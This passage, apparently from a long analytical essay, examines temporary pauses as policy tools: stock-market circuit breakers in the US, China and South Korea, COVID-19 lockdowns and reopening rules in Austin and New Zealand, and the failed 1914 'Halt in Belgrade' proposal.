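*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the paper, tests the model on real prices. The test used S&P 500 futures trades from 2013 to 2020 and measured how far the market was from the nearest threshold (Vereckey, *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*). As the market neared the threshold, volatility rose at an increasing rate, trading volume increased, and sharp falls became more likely.

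This is what the model predicts, but a market close to the threshold has already fallen steeply, and steep falls tend to be volatile with or without a circuit breaker. A better test would compare stocks that have a circuit breaker with similar stocks that don't. Brogaard and Roshak were able to do this in 2016 because the SEC had introduced halts for American stocks in stages. *Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020) reports that the comparison showed no magnet effect. Well-informed traders held back as the price approached the threshold, and extreme price movements became rarer and smaller.

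Research from other countries is inconsistent. In Taiwan, prices clearly accelerated toward the upper limit on daily movements but only weakly toward the lower one, whereas a study in India found that trading sped up only near the lower limit. Fear of being unable to sell can't explain the result in Taiwan. The evidence suggests that a magnet effect is possible but far from inevitable, and depends on the details of the rule.

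### When a halt makes people better off

Whether a halt helps depends on why people are trading. It harms those who trade to share risk, for instance by selling shares that have become too risky for them to someone better able to bear the risk. But some people trade on mistaken beliefs and lose money, and a halt protects them from those losses. In the 2024 paper by Chen and colleagues, a circuit breaker can make people better or worse off overall, depending on which kind of trading matters more.

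The protection can be very small. In the main example of the 2017 version, the better-informed investor starts the day with 90% of all wealth and ends it with an average of 90.43% without a circuit breaker and 90.36% with one. The rule therefore saves the mistaken investor about 0.07 percentage points of total wealth on average.

A halt could do more good by stopping a run. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, compare falling markets with bank runs, since shareholders may also sell only because they expect others to. In an earlier paper, which Guillaumie and colleagues summarize, Draus and Van Achter found that halts are most useful when few traders urgently need cash but many are unsure whether they will need it later. The unsure traders sell as a precaution and lose little by waiting. If many traders do need cash immediately, a halt prevents them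 from selling when they need to.

### The four halts of March 2020

The American circuit breaker stopped trading on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, as the pandemic spread. Before then, researchers could study only the halts of 1997.

The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade group, published one study, which Markets Media and Investment Executive covered. Another study, *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change in trading around the halts with the change in a comparison group to filter out what would have happened anyway. Kodres quotes the New York Stock Exchange's own account of prices after each halt.

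| Source | Evidence | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| World Federation of Exchanges | Detailed trading data for stocks near the cutoff for S&P 500 membership, before and after the halts | Steadier returns and less selling pressure afterward; traders held back just before the halts |
| *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* | Difference-in-differences on individual trades and quotes | Higher volatility and wider spreads just after reopening, but more trading and more buying of the worst-hit stocks |
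| New York Stock Exchange | Index levels for the rest of each day | On three days, prices stayed near the 7% threshold for most of the day; on 16 March, the fall later almost doubled |

The first two studies disagree less than they seem to. The difference-in-differences study found higher volatility immediately after reopening, but calmer trading could still have followed. Investment Executive reports that the federation's study also found wider bid-ask spreads after the halts. This means a larger gap between the best price a buyer offers and the best price a seller will accept, which makes it more expensive to trade immediately. Both studies also suggest that buyers came back, as the commission had hoped in 1988.

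They are less helpful on the magnet effect. Kodres thinks it occurred, because prices fell faster as they neared the threshold, but frightening news could also have caused that. The federation's finding that traders held back is more direct evidence, though the federation represents the exchanges that operate the halts and so has an interest in the answer. The exchanges' official review, *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), has the same weakness, since exchange representatives and industry advisers wrote it at the SEC's request.

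Hui Chen, who helped develop the model, told Vereckey that the market showed no obvious signs of malfunction as it approached the thresholds in March 2020, and would probably have been fine without the halts. This is compatible with both studies, since the halts may have done a little good or a little harm in a market that was mostly working. All four halts came within ten days during the same crisis, so they are closer to a single test of circuit breakers than to four separate ones.

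### Halts in single stocks

There is much more data on halts in individual stocks. European exchanges stop trading in one stock at a time. Guillaumie and colleagues, who worked with the EU's securities regulator, found 8,896 such halts between April and December 2016 in a sample of 10,000 stocks, funds and other investments. More than a thousand came on the day after the United Kingdom voted to leave the EU.

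The researchers compared the ten minutes before and after 4,250 of the halts. Prices were usually less volatile afterward, but spreads were wider. The fall in volatility is weaker evidence than it looks, because halts come when prices are moving unusually fast, and they would probably have slowed down anyway. For technical reasons, the researchers also had to exclude halts in the same stock within ten minutes of each other, which they acknowledge are the clearest cases of a market under stress.

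Hautsch and Horvath (2017), in *How Effective are Trading Pauses?*, used a comparison group to study American single-stock halts. They found no cooling effect, though the halts did interrupt price trends and help traders find a suitable price. Brugler and Linton (2014), in *Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange*, found that halts did little for the halted stock but helped stop trouble from spreading to other stocks in a falling market. So a halt may be useful even if it doesn't calm traders, because it gives them time to work out a price and limits the damage to other stocks.

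Guillaumie and colleagues also studied stocks that trade on several exchanges. When the main exchange halted trading in a stock, trading on the smaller exchanges almost stopped too, although they remained open, because investors were waiting for the main exchange to set a new price. The researchers call this a "hidden" circuit breaker. A partial pause can therefore stop activity elsewhere if everyone depends on the party that has paused.

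### China's four-day experiment

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016, after a turbulent year for its stock market. A fall of 5% in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 7% would close the market for the day.

Both happened on the first trading day, 4 January, and again on 7 January, when the market closed half an hour after it opened, leaving at most 15 minutes of trading. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, and the index rose by 2% the next day. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, find that the halts made the market more volatile and delayed the adjustment of prices to new information.

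A common explanation is that the two thresholds were too close together. When trading resumed after the first halt, a further fall of about 2% would end trading for the rest of the day, so traders had a strong reason to sell at once. The American halts provide a rough test of this explanation.

| Halts | First two thresholds | Gap (percentage points) | After trading resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 27 October 1997 | 4.5% and about 7.1% | 2.6 | Second threshold reached in 24 minutes |
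| China, 4 January 2016 | 5% and 7% | 2 | Second threshold reached in 7 minutes |
| China, 7 January 2016 | 5% and 7% | 2 | Market closed within half an hour of opening |
| United States, March 2020 (four days) | 7% and 13% | 6 | Second threshold never reached |

The pattern fits the explanation but doesn't prove that traders feared being locked in. A falling market is more likely to fall another 2% than another 6%, whatever traders think of the rule. On 16 March 2020, a second threshold at 9% would have stopped the market again even without a magnet effect. The seven minutes on 4 January and the rebound after the regulator dropped the rule suggest that fear of closure contributed, though one good day is weak evidence.

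The gap also can't explain why the first halts occurred. Chen argues that a volatile market like China's needs wider thresholds than the American market, but China chose tighter ones. Guillaumie and colleagues add that the rule took effect when the market was already under stress, and that everyone knew the thresholds. With a wider gap, China might have avoided the early closures, but it would probably still have had the 15-minute halts.

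### South Korea in 2026

South Korea has recently used its circuit breaker unusually often. Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026) describes the rule, which is triggered by falls of 8%, 15% and 20%. The first two thresholds stop trading for 20 minutes, followed by a ten-minute auction that sets a single price, and the third closes the market for the day. Trading stopped on 28 July, when the main Kospi index fell by just over 8%, and again the next day, which was the eighth halt of the year according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). Silva's *How Kospi Circuit Breakers Halt Trading* (2026) reports that trading on both the Kospi and the smaller Kosdaq stopped for 20 minutes on 15 October.

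By comparison, the American rule stopped trading on only five days between 1988 and 2020. Eight halts in seven months suggest the Korean threshold is too tight for such a volatile year, although it is hard to say whether the halts added to the volatility.

The July halt also shows that a trigger based on an index can stop trading in hundreds of companies largely because of trouble at two of them. The chipmakers Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, which fell by 9% and 11%, were driving the Kospi down. The Kosdaq had fallen by 6.5% at that point and had not reached its own threshold.

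### Choosing a trigger

A price is easy to measure and hard to dispute, but Chen thinks exchanges should also look for direct signs that a market has stopped working properly. The economist Ananth Madhavan proposed tying the trigger to trading volume and spreads, according to Sifat and Mohamad. Exchanges could use such measures to tell a panic from an orderly fall, but outsiders would find them harder to check. If only an expert can tell whether the market has crossed the threshold, the rule is partly discretionary again.

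The reference price also affects which price moves trigger a halt. The American market-wide rule uses the previous day's close, so it will eventually catch a slow decline. Many European exchanges also compare each price with the last trade, which catches sudden jumps such as those caused by a mistyped order.

The distance to the first threshold should depend on how much prices normally move. In a market that typically moves by 1% a day, a fall of 5% is rare, while in one that moves by 2.5%, it is only twice the usual move. The second threshold needs to be far enough from the first that traders can resume trading after a halt without immediately fearing another. This gap matters most if the second halt is much longer, as it was in China.

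The length of a halt should depend on what people need to do during it. Kodres thinks the most reliable benefit of a halt is that it gives exchanges time to process a backlog of trades. It also lets clearing houses, which guarantee that both sides of a trade will pay, check their members' finances and ask for more money. These jobs take minutes, and a longer closure gives traders more reason to sell before it begins. On most of the European exchanges that Guillaumie and colleagues studied, halts averaged about four minutes. Borsa Italiana averaged ten and extended some halts to as long as 50. It also helps if exchanges restart together, which the American exchanges failed to do in March 2020.

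An exchange could keep its thresholds secret so that traders can't rush to trade before prices reach them, and about half of the European exchanges in the study did. But traders who don't know when a market will reopen may be less willing to buy. Guillaumie and colleagues found no clear evidence on whether secrecy helps. Some exchanges compromise by holding an auction after a halt and ending it at a random moment.

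Someone also has to be able to override the rule. On many European exchanges, trading stops automatically, but if prices remain outside the permitted range, the halt continues until staff end it. This seems sensible, because an unnecessary halt does little harm, while a mistaken restart may cause another halt. Letting an official cancel a halt just before it begins would be riskier, since traders would have to guess what the official would do, and anyone who stood to lose from the halt would press for it to be cancelled.

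It is better to change the rule itself between crises. China had to scrap its rule within four days of introducing it. In 2022, the SEC described a New York Stock Exchange proposal for regular industry-wide tests and a report with recommendations after every market-wide halt.

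## Keeping up and ending a costly pause: COVID-19 lockdowns

A trading halt under the American circuit breaker usually ends after 15 minutes, whether or not traders feel ready. Governments that closed schools and workplaces in early 2020 had no similar fixed limit, so they had to keep deciding whether to continue as the harm from the closures grew.

Suppose 1,000 people a day catch a virus, and the number doubles every three days. In 21 days it doubles seven times and reaches 128,000 a day. If a lockdown holds infections level for those 21 days, the figure is still 1,000, which is 128 times lower. But if the government then lifts the lockdown and nothing else has changed, infections start doubling again and reach 128,000 a day on day 42, three weeks later than they would have without it. Supporters who cite the 128-fold reduction and opponents who cite the three-week delay are therefore both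 describing the lockdown's effect correctly.

A stricter lockdown delays the epidemic for longer. If infections halve every seven days, they fall from 1,000 a day to 125 by day 21 and take nine more days to climb back to 1,000, so three weeks of closure delay the epidemic by thirty days. If they fall to zero, the delay lasts until someone brings the virus back. Starting sooner doesn't lengthen the delay, but fewer people fall ill during it. If a lockdown only holds infections steady, starting it three days late holds them at 2,000 a day instead of 1,000, which adds 21,000 infections over the three weeks.

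### Waiting for a vaccine

A delay is worth much more if something that makes the virus less deadly may arrive in the meantime, because someone who dies in spring can't use a vaccine that arrives in winter. Van Wijnbergen (2022), in *Lockdowns as options*, uses this fact to work out the option value of a lockdown. Each person the lockdown keeps alive can benefit later if a vaccine arrives and works.

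The simplest version of the model has two stages. In the first, the government either locks down or lets the virus spread, and more people die if it spreads. A vaccine may then arrive. If it works, nobody else dies. If no working vaccine arrives, the epidemic continues until so many people are immune that it can't keep growing, and the final death toll is the same with or without the lockdown. The lockdown therefore saves lives only if the vaccine succeeds, and the expected number of lives saved is

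p × N × (L − F)

Here p is the probability that an effective vaccine arrives at the end of the first stage, and N is the initial population. L is the fraction of people still alive at the end of that stage if the government locks down, and F is the fraction still alive if the virus spreads freely.

Van Wijnbergen takes the death rates from a simulation in which each infected person at first infects three others and the vaccine arrives after 320 days. If the virus spreads freely, 97% of people have caught it by then and 1.9% have died. Under repeated lockdowns, 40% have caught it and 0.8% have died. L − F is therefore 0.992 − 0.981, or 0.011. In a country of 10 million, lockdowns would save 55,000 lives on average if the vaccine had a 50% chance of success, and about 4,200 if it had a 3.8% chance.

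The full version adds two benefits that don't depend on a vaccine. People who die later gain some extra life, and fewer die in total. An epidemic starts to shrink once enough people are immune, but those infected at the peak still pass the virus on. A lower peak means fewer people are infected at that point. Without a vaccine, 82% of people eventually catch the virus under repeated lockdowns, compared with 97% if it spreads freely. The second column below shows van Wijnbergen's totals, which value a life at $7 million. The third column is calculated from them.

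| Chance of an effective vaccine | Value of the lockdowns, as a share of one year's GDP | Part of that value due to the vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7% | 51% | 8% |
| 10% | 62% | 24% |
| 20% | 77% | 39% |
| 50% | 122% | 61% |
| 100% | 197% | 76% |

Each extra percentage point in the chance of a vaccine adds about 1.5% of GDP. The 2.7% is the share of earlier vaccines that got from the first phase of human testing to a licence (about 3.8%), multiplied by an assumed effectiveness of 70%. With a fully effective vaccine, it would be 3.8%.

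Van Wijnbergen concludes that the case for a lockdown gets stronger as uncertainty about a vaccine's effectiveness falls, but this is true only if the news is good. In the formula, a vaccine that is certain to prevent half of all deaths is worth the same as one that is equally likely to be perfect or useless. By the general option-value rule, the uncertain vaccine is worth more if trial results arrive while the government can still change course, because it can end the lockdown if the trial fails.

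An earlier draft, van Wijnbergen's *Lockdowns as options* (2021), considers the months after vaccine trials have succeeded, when factories have yet to produce enough doses. People are most tired of the lockdown by then, but the case for continuing it is also strongest, because the chance of an effective vaccine is close to 100%.

Some of the model's assumptions understate the value of waiting. The 3.8% is a single candidate's chance of success, but many teams were working on COVID-19 vaccines. If fifty candidates each had an independent 3.8% chance, the probability of at least one success would be about 86%. Real candidates share some weaknesses, but 3.8% is surely too low for the whole effort.

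Other assumptions overstate it. The 320-day wait is meant to run from the first infections, on 19 November 2019, to the American approval of a vaccine, on 11 December 2020. Those dates are 388 days apart, and more people would have caught the virus under lockdown in the extra two months. The model also leaves out the cost of the lockdown itself, so the second column shows the most a lockdown could cost and still be worthwhile. And it compares lockdowns with a world in which people carry on as normal while nearly everyone falls ill. Van Wijnbergen cites evidence that many Americans stayed at home without an order as a reason to doubt that lockdowns did much economic harm. If many people stayed at home anyway, the orders also prevented fewer infections than the model assumes.

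The best policy can depend on how long the wait will last. *Lockdown interventions in SIR models* (2021) finds that a government planning for a short period should lock down severely to stop the virus from spreading, while one planning for a long period should let the population reach immunity gradually, because suppression would cost too much. The paper leaves vaccines aside, but a government that expects one soon is in effect planning for a short period. Two governments with the same values and data could therefore choose opposite policies because they disagree about when a vaccine will come.

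### One number for closing and another for reopening

In *Looking at the Management of the COVID-19 Lockdown* (May 2020), Boyer and Gravel described a lockdown as a sequence of options. A government that reopens schools can close them again if infections rise, and they thought such reversals would often be a sign of good management. This is a fair defence of a government that changes its mind, but every reversal costs money. A restaurant that reopens has to buy food and recall its staff, and if it closes a week later it loses most of what it spent.

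*Optimal interventions of infectious disease* (Sun and Liu, 2023) models a government that incurs costs from infections and from each day of lockdown, plus a separate cost for starting each new lockdown. The best policy has two thresholds. The government locks down when infections rise above the higher one and reopens only when they fall below the lower one. The gap between the thresholds depends on the cost of starting a lockdown and disappears as that cost falls to zero.

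In their main example, the government locks down when 49.3% of people are infected and reopens when that falls to 3.3%. This is the cheapest policy when starting a lockdown costs 0.2, but if it costs more than 0.266, the government should never lock down. These percentages don't apply to COVID-19, because the disease in the example gives no immunity and each infected person infects at most one other on average, even without a lockdown. But having separate thresholds for closing and reopening doesn't depend on those details. Bichuch (2021), in *Optimal Switching between Locking Down and Opening the Economy*, also finds two thresholds, using a different model that includes the economy.

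Austin, Texas, used a practical version. Its mayor and county judge asked for the analysis in Duque, Morton and colleagues (2020), *Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges*. Under the proposed rule, the city would lock down when new hospital admissions, averaged over seven days, passed 80 a day (215 from October 2020). It could reopen only when admissions were below the same number and hospitals were less than 60% full. The second condition serves the same purpose as a lower threshold for reopening, since admissions can fall while the wards are still crowded. The researchers compared this rule with the extremes up to September 2021.

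| Policy | Days of lockdown | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Lockdown throughout | 555 | 81 |
| No lockdown after 1 May 2020 | 38 | 2,957, plus deaths caused by full hospitals |
| Admissions rule | 135 | 2,929 |
| Admissions rule, with weaker protection for vulnerable people | 346 | 6,527 |

The rule meets the city's goal of keeping hospitals from being overwhelmed while locking down for as few days as possible. A cruder trigger of 50 admissions a day would have required more than 150 extra days of lockdown. But apart from preventing the deaths that full hospitals would cause, the rule saves hardly anyone compared with reopening for good. The projections assume that no vaccine will arrive before they end, so people who avoid the virus in one wave catch it in the next. In van Wijnbergen's terms, the rule gives no weight to the option. A vaccine was approved within seven months, and a city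 expecting one would have had good reason to lock down sooner and reopen later.

Intermediate steps reduce the time a city spends in full lockdown. *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity with minimal closures* (Yang, Sürer and colleagues, 2021) describes a four-stage system for Austin that tightened when average daily hospital admissions passed 10, 20 and 120. In the median simulation, the city spent 14 days in the strictest stage, compared with 65 under the best two-stage system. Each stage had to last at least 14 days, which kept the city from switching back and forth.

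The choice of measurement mattered as much as the number of stages. Yang and colleagues applied France's thresholds to Austin, using the share of intensive care beds occupied by COVID-19 patients. Under those thresholds, the city would spend a median of 39 days in the strictest stage and still have a 38% chance of running out of intensive care beds. By the time those beds fill up, many of the next patients are already infected. Admissions give an earlier warning. Case counts may give an even earlier one, but they also depend on the amount of testing.

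Staying locked down for a while after a threshold allows reopening can reduce the total time in lockdown. *Infection dynamics of COVID-19 virus under lockdown and reopening* (2020) finds that the main way to reduce this total is to avoid a second outbreak, and it tests policies that reopen only once hospitals have probably admitted 90% of the critical cases. In Federico and Ferrari's simulations in *Taming the Spread of an Epidemic by Lockdown Policies* (2020), the best lockdown starts earlier, lasts longer and is milder when the virus spreads more erratically.

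### Promising to reopen

During a bank run, a government has trouble convincing people that it will keep the banks closed. Lockdowns create the opposite problem, because businesses need to know when they can open.

*When imposing a pandemic lockdown, promises matter* (Horwich, 2021) explains a theory that began when the economist Christian Moser noticed that the owner of his local pizza shop didn't know whether to keep paying rent. To be open in three months, a shop has to renew its lease and order supplies now. When officials review the lockdown three months later, the owner has already spent the money or decided not to. Officials can't change that, so they ignore the effect of lockdowns on investment and choose a longer or stricter lockdown than they would have promised at the start. Owners expect this and invest less.

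*Pandemic Lockdown* (Moser and Yared, 2020) finds that a government that cannot commit in advance locks down significantly more severely than is best for society. The resulting economic loss is greater if the virus spreads faster or the vaccine takes longer to arrive. Rules that limit the government's discretion can help even when officials learn things during the epidemic that nobody could have written into a rule.

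In the simulations that Horwich describes, the committed government locks down less, people consume more, and more of them become infected and die. Moser and Yared count this as an improvement because the economic gain outweighs the deaths at the value they place on a life. Someone who values lives more highly would want a stricter plan, though still one announced in advance. The model also assumes that officials want what is best for the public. If they mainly fear angry voters, they may reopen too soon, and a useful commitment would have to prevent that.

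A government can commit to ending a lockdown on a set date or when a condition is met. A date is much easier for a shop owner to plan around. But in March 2020 President Trump asked Americans for 15 days to slow the spread, and two weeks later the virus was still spreading. To keep a promise to reopen on a set date, a government has to ignore what it has learned in the meantime, which defeats much of the purpose of waiting.

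The commitment that Moser and Yared describe can be a plan that depends on events. Less than two months after closing the state, New York's governor announced seven measurements to guide reopening. In September 2020, Florida's governor barred local governments from limiting restaurants to less than half their capacity. Owners had no date, but they knew the strictest capacity limit to expect. Minnesota's governor extended the state's emergency 14 times and then ended it as part of a budget deal, which businesses could not have planned for.

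In an epidemic, it is usually better to promise that a lockdown will end when a condition is met than to promise an end date, as long as the condition is achievable. A new variant can make it unachievable, as happened in New Zealand in 2021, so it also helps to set a date for reviewing the condition.

### What Austin and New Zealand did with the time

Austin ordered people to stay at home on 24 March 2020. Over the next two months, scientists, hospitals and elected officials worked out the staged alert system together. The city also began publishing daily hospital admissions, which few places did. The city used the time well but didn't control when the pause ended. Texas required a first phase of reopening on 1 May, and the alert system didn't start until 13 May. When admissions surged in June, officials at least had an agreed set of thresholds and an estimate of how many intensive care beds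 they could use.

New Zealand's government, which could decide for itself, closed the border and locked down to eliminate the virus. By early 2021 it had a system of alert levels. The Cabinet Office's *COVID 19 Resurgence second review alert level settings further auckland community cases* (2021) shows ministers using eight factors, four of them about health, to choose the level. The factors guided ministers' judgment without binding them to a particular decision.

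This worked well while lockdowns could bring infections back to zero, but they no longer could once the more contagious Delta variant reached Auckland in August 2021. RNZ's *Covid-19 response inquiry finds government's response effective but late, poorly communicated* (2026) reports that a Royal Commission, in the second phase of its inquiry, found that officials should have begun planning much earlier in 2021 for a policy of limiting the virus instead of eliminating it. Because officials had not looked at alternatives, they found it hard to stop and rethink.

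Officials may have done some planning without publicising it. The Office of the Auditor-General's *Our preparedness and response must keep improving* mentions a schedule of COVID-19 scenario planning that ran until May 2022, but the office had seen no public reporting on whether officials carried it out. The responsible department, however, reported meeting its readiness targets.

The government also missed an opportunity with testing. It relied on laboratory tests because they were the most accurate, and was slow to approve rapid ones. By the time it tried to buy rapid tests, other countries had already placed large numbers of orders, according to *Ardern responds to criticism from Royal Commission's final report into Covid response* (Gabel, 2026). Demand then overwhelmed the laboratories. Prioritizing accuracy was reasonable when a single missed case could start an outbreak, but much less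 so once the virus was already spreading.

### How Auckland's lockdown ended

Auckland stayed in lockdown for 107 days. On 4 October, nearly two months in, Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern hinted that the country was moving away from elimination but did not say clearly what would replace it. According to The Spinoff, the inquiry's first phase heard that ministers were reluctant to announce the change because they feared how the public would react to the virus becoming established. People in Auckland therefore no longer knew what the lockdown was for or what would end it.

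Ministers lifted the city's lockdown largely because of how three months of restrictions were affecting people. Trust was falling, and some residents had begun to break rules they thought no longer worked. The government kept the city closed for the last four days to allow more testing, against the written recommendation of Ashley Bloomfield, the Director-General of Health. But Chris Hipkins, then COVID-19 response minister and now Labour Party leader, says Bloomfield argued for the extension at the cabinet meeting, according to Lynch (2026), in *Hipkins says ministers were not given key vaccine risk advice*.

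Whoever is right about the meeting, the four days matter less than the months when nobody prepared an alternative. The decision also lacked useful information. RNZ (2024) reports that the first phase of the inquiry saw no evidence that the modelling behind the end of the lockdowns allowed for vaccine protection fading over time. Fading protection makes a long delay after vaccination less valuable, so it could have been a reason to reopen sooner.

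The final report, the Royal Commission of Inquiry into COVID-19 Lessons Learned's *Whītiki Aotearoa* (2026), concludes that most of the decisions were considered and appropriate, but that the government did not adapt its policies early enough to later variants. Health Minister Simeon Brown, a political opponent of the government that made those decisions, differs from the report mainly in stressing the criticism. In *COVID-19 Inquiry released* (2026), he says restrictions were balanced at first but lasted longer than public health advice recommended.

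The commission recommends presenting any future elimination strategy as temporary from the start, so that a government can change course more easily without seeming to admit defeat. In July 2026, the government accepted all 63 recommendations from the two phases at least in part, and agreed to publish within five working days the advice behind major decisions on people's rights, according to the New Zealand Government's *Government responds to COVID-19 Inquiry* (2026). It decided against a separate pandemic law and will review the existing Health Act instead. Prompt publication would make it harder for a government to extend a lockdown against advice without explaining why, but the government would still need a plan for what comes next.

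### What lockdowns saved

To estimate how many lives a lockdown saved, researchers have to work out what would have happened without it, and their methods can give very different answers.

One way to estimate a lockdown's effect is to fit a model to local data from before and after the order. Duque and colleagues used Austin's hospital data up to mid-April 2020 and estimated that the stay-at-home order cut transmission by about 95%. Yang and colleagues, with data up to October, estimated that the strictest stage cut it by 78%. With a cut of 78%, each infected person infects about one other, so a lockdown only holds infections level, as in the example of the 21-day pause. On the same baseline, a cut of 95% would leave each person infecting about 0.2 others, and the outbreak would quickly collapse. The later estimate draws on more data, including a summer surge, so it is probably safer for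 planning. Neither estimate can separate the effect of the order from that of people who would have stayed at home anyway.

Another method is to compare countries. By January 2024, COVID-19 had caused or contributed to about 5,500 deaths in New Zealand, or roughly 11 per 10,000 people. The United States had already reported about 18 per 10,000 by May 2021. New Zealanders also spent less time in lockdown than people in many other countries. This fits the arithmetic, because a lockdown that eliminates the virus buys time until the next case gets in, and a closed border can delay that case for a long time. Researchers writing for PHCC, a New Zealand public health group, compare the country's experience with what would probably have happened if it had done what most countries did, and favour elimination for any pandemic at least as severe as COVID-19.

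The comparison is good evidence for New Zealand's strategy as a whole, but weaker evidence for lockdowns. A remote island country can close its border far more easily than Texas. Without a closed border, a lockdown of the same length would have bought much less time.

### What did not come back

Shops can reopen within days of a lockdown ending, but many of the losses remain. Reopening schools doesn't give children back the months of lessons they missed, and pupils in many countries later scored lower on tests than earlier classes had. Because of New Zealand's infection controls, some people in hospitals and care homes died isolated from their families. NZ Herald reports from the first phase of the inquiry that the long Auckland lockdown also significantly affected people's mental health.

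The models handle these losses badly. Sun and Liu treat every day of lockdown as equally harmful, and Duque and colleagues just count the days. But the tenth week without school may do a child more harm than the first, and a business can survive one month without customers more easily than four. If the harm per day grows, a single long lockdown is worse than the models suggest, and the advice to wait before reopening is less convincing. Boyer and Gravel's description is more realistic because it includes irreversible losses of life and income both from keeping a lockdown and from lifting it, but they don't quantify these losses.

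The financial cost is also hard to attribute to lockdowns. New Zealand's Treasury put the total cost of the pandemic at $66 billion. But the commission found that more than half of the $60 billion response fund went to things not directly related to the pandemic, so much of the resulting debt is a poor measure of what lockdowns cost. Some of the remaining costs would have arisen without lockdowns, because frightened customers would have stayed away from shops and restaurants anyway.

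Loss of trust may be the most lasting harm. Some New Zealanders lost all faith in the government during the pandemic and remain hostile to it. People told the commission they were angry about restrictions that stayed in force after circumstances had changed, but vaccine requirements and a worldwide rise in misinformation also contributed. In its first phase, the inquiry warned that this loss of trust could make it harder to respond to another pandemic. Lockdowns depend on most people complying voluntarily, so if a government keeps one going for too long, fewer people may comply with the next, and it may buy less time.

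## How buying time fails

Auckland's lockdown continued for two months after ministers had begun to give up its original aim. Other pauses fail much earlier because a key party never stops what it is doing. In still others, the people who called the pause use it to avoid a decision they dislike.

### When someone who matters won't stop

On the morning of 30 July 1914, a diplomatic solution to the crisis between Austria-Hungary and Serbia seemed in sight at last (Martel, 2014, *The month that changed the world*). Germany was urging its ally Austria-Hungary to occupy the Serbian capital, stop there and negotiate. By five that afternoon, Russia had ordered general mobilisation, the call-up of its whole army. Within a week, most of Europe's great powers were at war.

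The crisis had begun a month earlier, when an assassin killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia and sent it an ultimatum, and Serbia accepted most of the demands. Russia supported Serbia, and France was Russia's ally. Belgrade lay just across the border from Austria-Hungary, whose army could in theory seize the city, hold it to make sure Serbia kept its promises, and go no further. Historians call this proposal the "Halt in Belgrade".

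It was a partial pause that would have stopped one army while leaving the others free to prepare. Whoever stops risks losing ground to those who don't, so each party has a reason to insist that someone else stop first. A partial pause can even speed up the activity it doesn't cover, as Michigan's bank holiday did in 1933.

| 1914 | Steps toward a halt | Steps toward war |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | Kaiser Wilhelm II proposes the halt in the morning, and his chancellor sends it to Vienna later that day | Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia just before noon and shells Belgrade that night |
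| 29 July | Britain's foreign secretary, Edward Grey, makes a similar proposal; the Tsar cancels general mobilisation minutes before the order goes out | Germany warns Russia that it will mobilise if Russian preparations continue |
| 30 July | Germany presses Vienna to accept; a telegram from King George V backs the halt shortly before midnight | Germany's chief of staff urges Vienna to mobilise fully against Russia; Russia orders general mobilisation |
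| 31 July | Ministers in Vienna agree in principle to consider British mediation | They insist on continuing the war in Serbia and require Russia to stop mobilising |

Historians differ about whose idea it was. Rauchensteiner (2014), in *The First World War*, calls it a British proposal that the Kaiser suddenly found worth considering. But the dates suggest that the Kaiser had it first. Martel describes him proposing it on the morning of 28 July, after he read Serbia's reply to the ultimatum and decided that the reply removed every cause for war. Grey proposed his version a day later.

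The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, weakened the idea when he passed it on. His telegram, reprinted in *Die Krisis* (Bülow, 1922), a defence of German policy, instructed the ambassador in Vienna to avoid any impression that Germany wanted to hold Austria back. In *The illusion of limited war*, Jarausch (2012) calls Bethmann's policy a "calculated risk", because he was backing a local war that might become a continental one. Britain then warned him that it might not stay out of a wider war. His messages to Vienna the following night were far more urgent, but on the day they arrived, General Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of staff, promised the Austrians unconditional support.

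One explanation for the failure is that military plans left no room to stop. Rauchensteiner points out that Austria-Hungary planned to attack Serbia from the west, through mountains and forest, and to take Belgrade only after it held large parts of the country. That plan ruled out a halt in Belgrade. Austria-Hungary's chief of staff also had to know by the fifth day of mobilisation whether Russia would fight, because after that he could not redirect his troop trains without losing much time. Russian generals told the Tsar that mobilising against Austria-Hungary alone would cause chaos and leave the country exposed to Germany. In Paris, General Joseph Joffre warned that France would lose 15 to 20 kilometres of territory for each day of delay.

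Herwig (2011), in *"Military Doomsday Machine"?*, rejects this explanation. He argues that in every capital the generals' pleas for mobilisation achieved nothing until the politicians had decided on war. The Tsar's cancelled order supports his argument, because it shows that one man could still stop the largest army in Europe at the last minute. So do Vienna's reasons for refusing. On 31 July, Foreign Minister Leopold Berchtold told his colleagues that they would gain nothing from merely occupying Belgrade, because the Serbian army would survive and they would have to fight it in two or three years under worse conditions.

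Vienna's unwillingness was probably enough to defeat the halt, even if the army could have carried it out. Berchtold objected to the result the halt would have produced, and a different war plan would not have changed that. The army had also asked for another 14 days to get fully ready, so the advance that the halt was supposed to stop had hardly begun. The timetables did more harm in St Petersburg and Berlin, where they limited how long anyone would wait for Vienna to answer. The political scientist Levy similarly concludes that leaders had some room to manoeuvre, but not much, and less as the crisis went on.

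Bülow claims that German mediation had nearly succeeded and that Russia's mobilisation destroyed it. But he concedes that Vienna was determined not to stop its operations in Serbia, even at the risk of a world war. One minister there welcomed the conditions attached to British mediation because they would gain time for the war in Serbia to continue, which was the opposite of what London and Berlin intended.

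By 29 July, Berchtold was willing to repeat that Austria-Hungary wanted no Serbian territory, but he put off answering the question about limiting its operations. This delay was a warning sign, because a government that wants a pause seldom needs time to decide whether to accept one. When the party that has to stop responds warmly to everything except the request to stop, a mediator should assume that it is refusing. It also helps to ask what everyone else will be doing during the pause. U Thant's request in the Cuban missile crisis did better partly because it asked each side to hold back something it could control with a single order.

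### When the temporary measure stays

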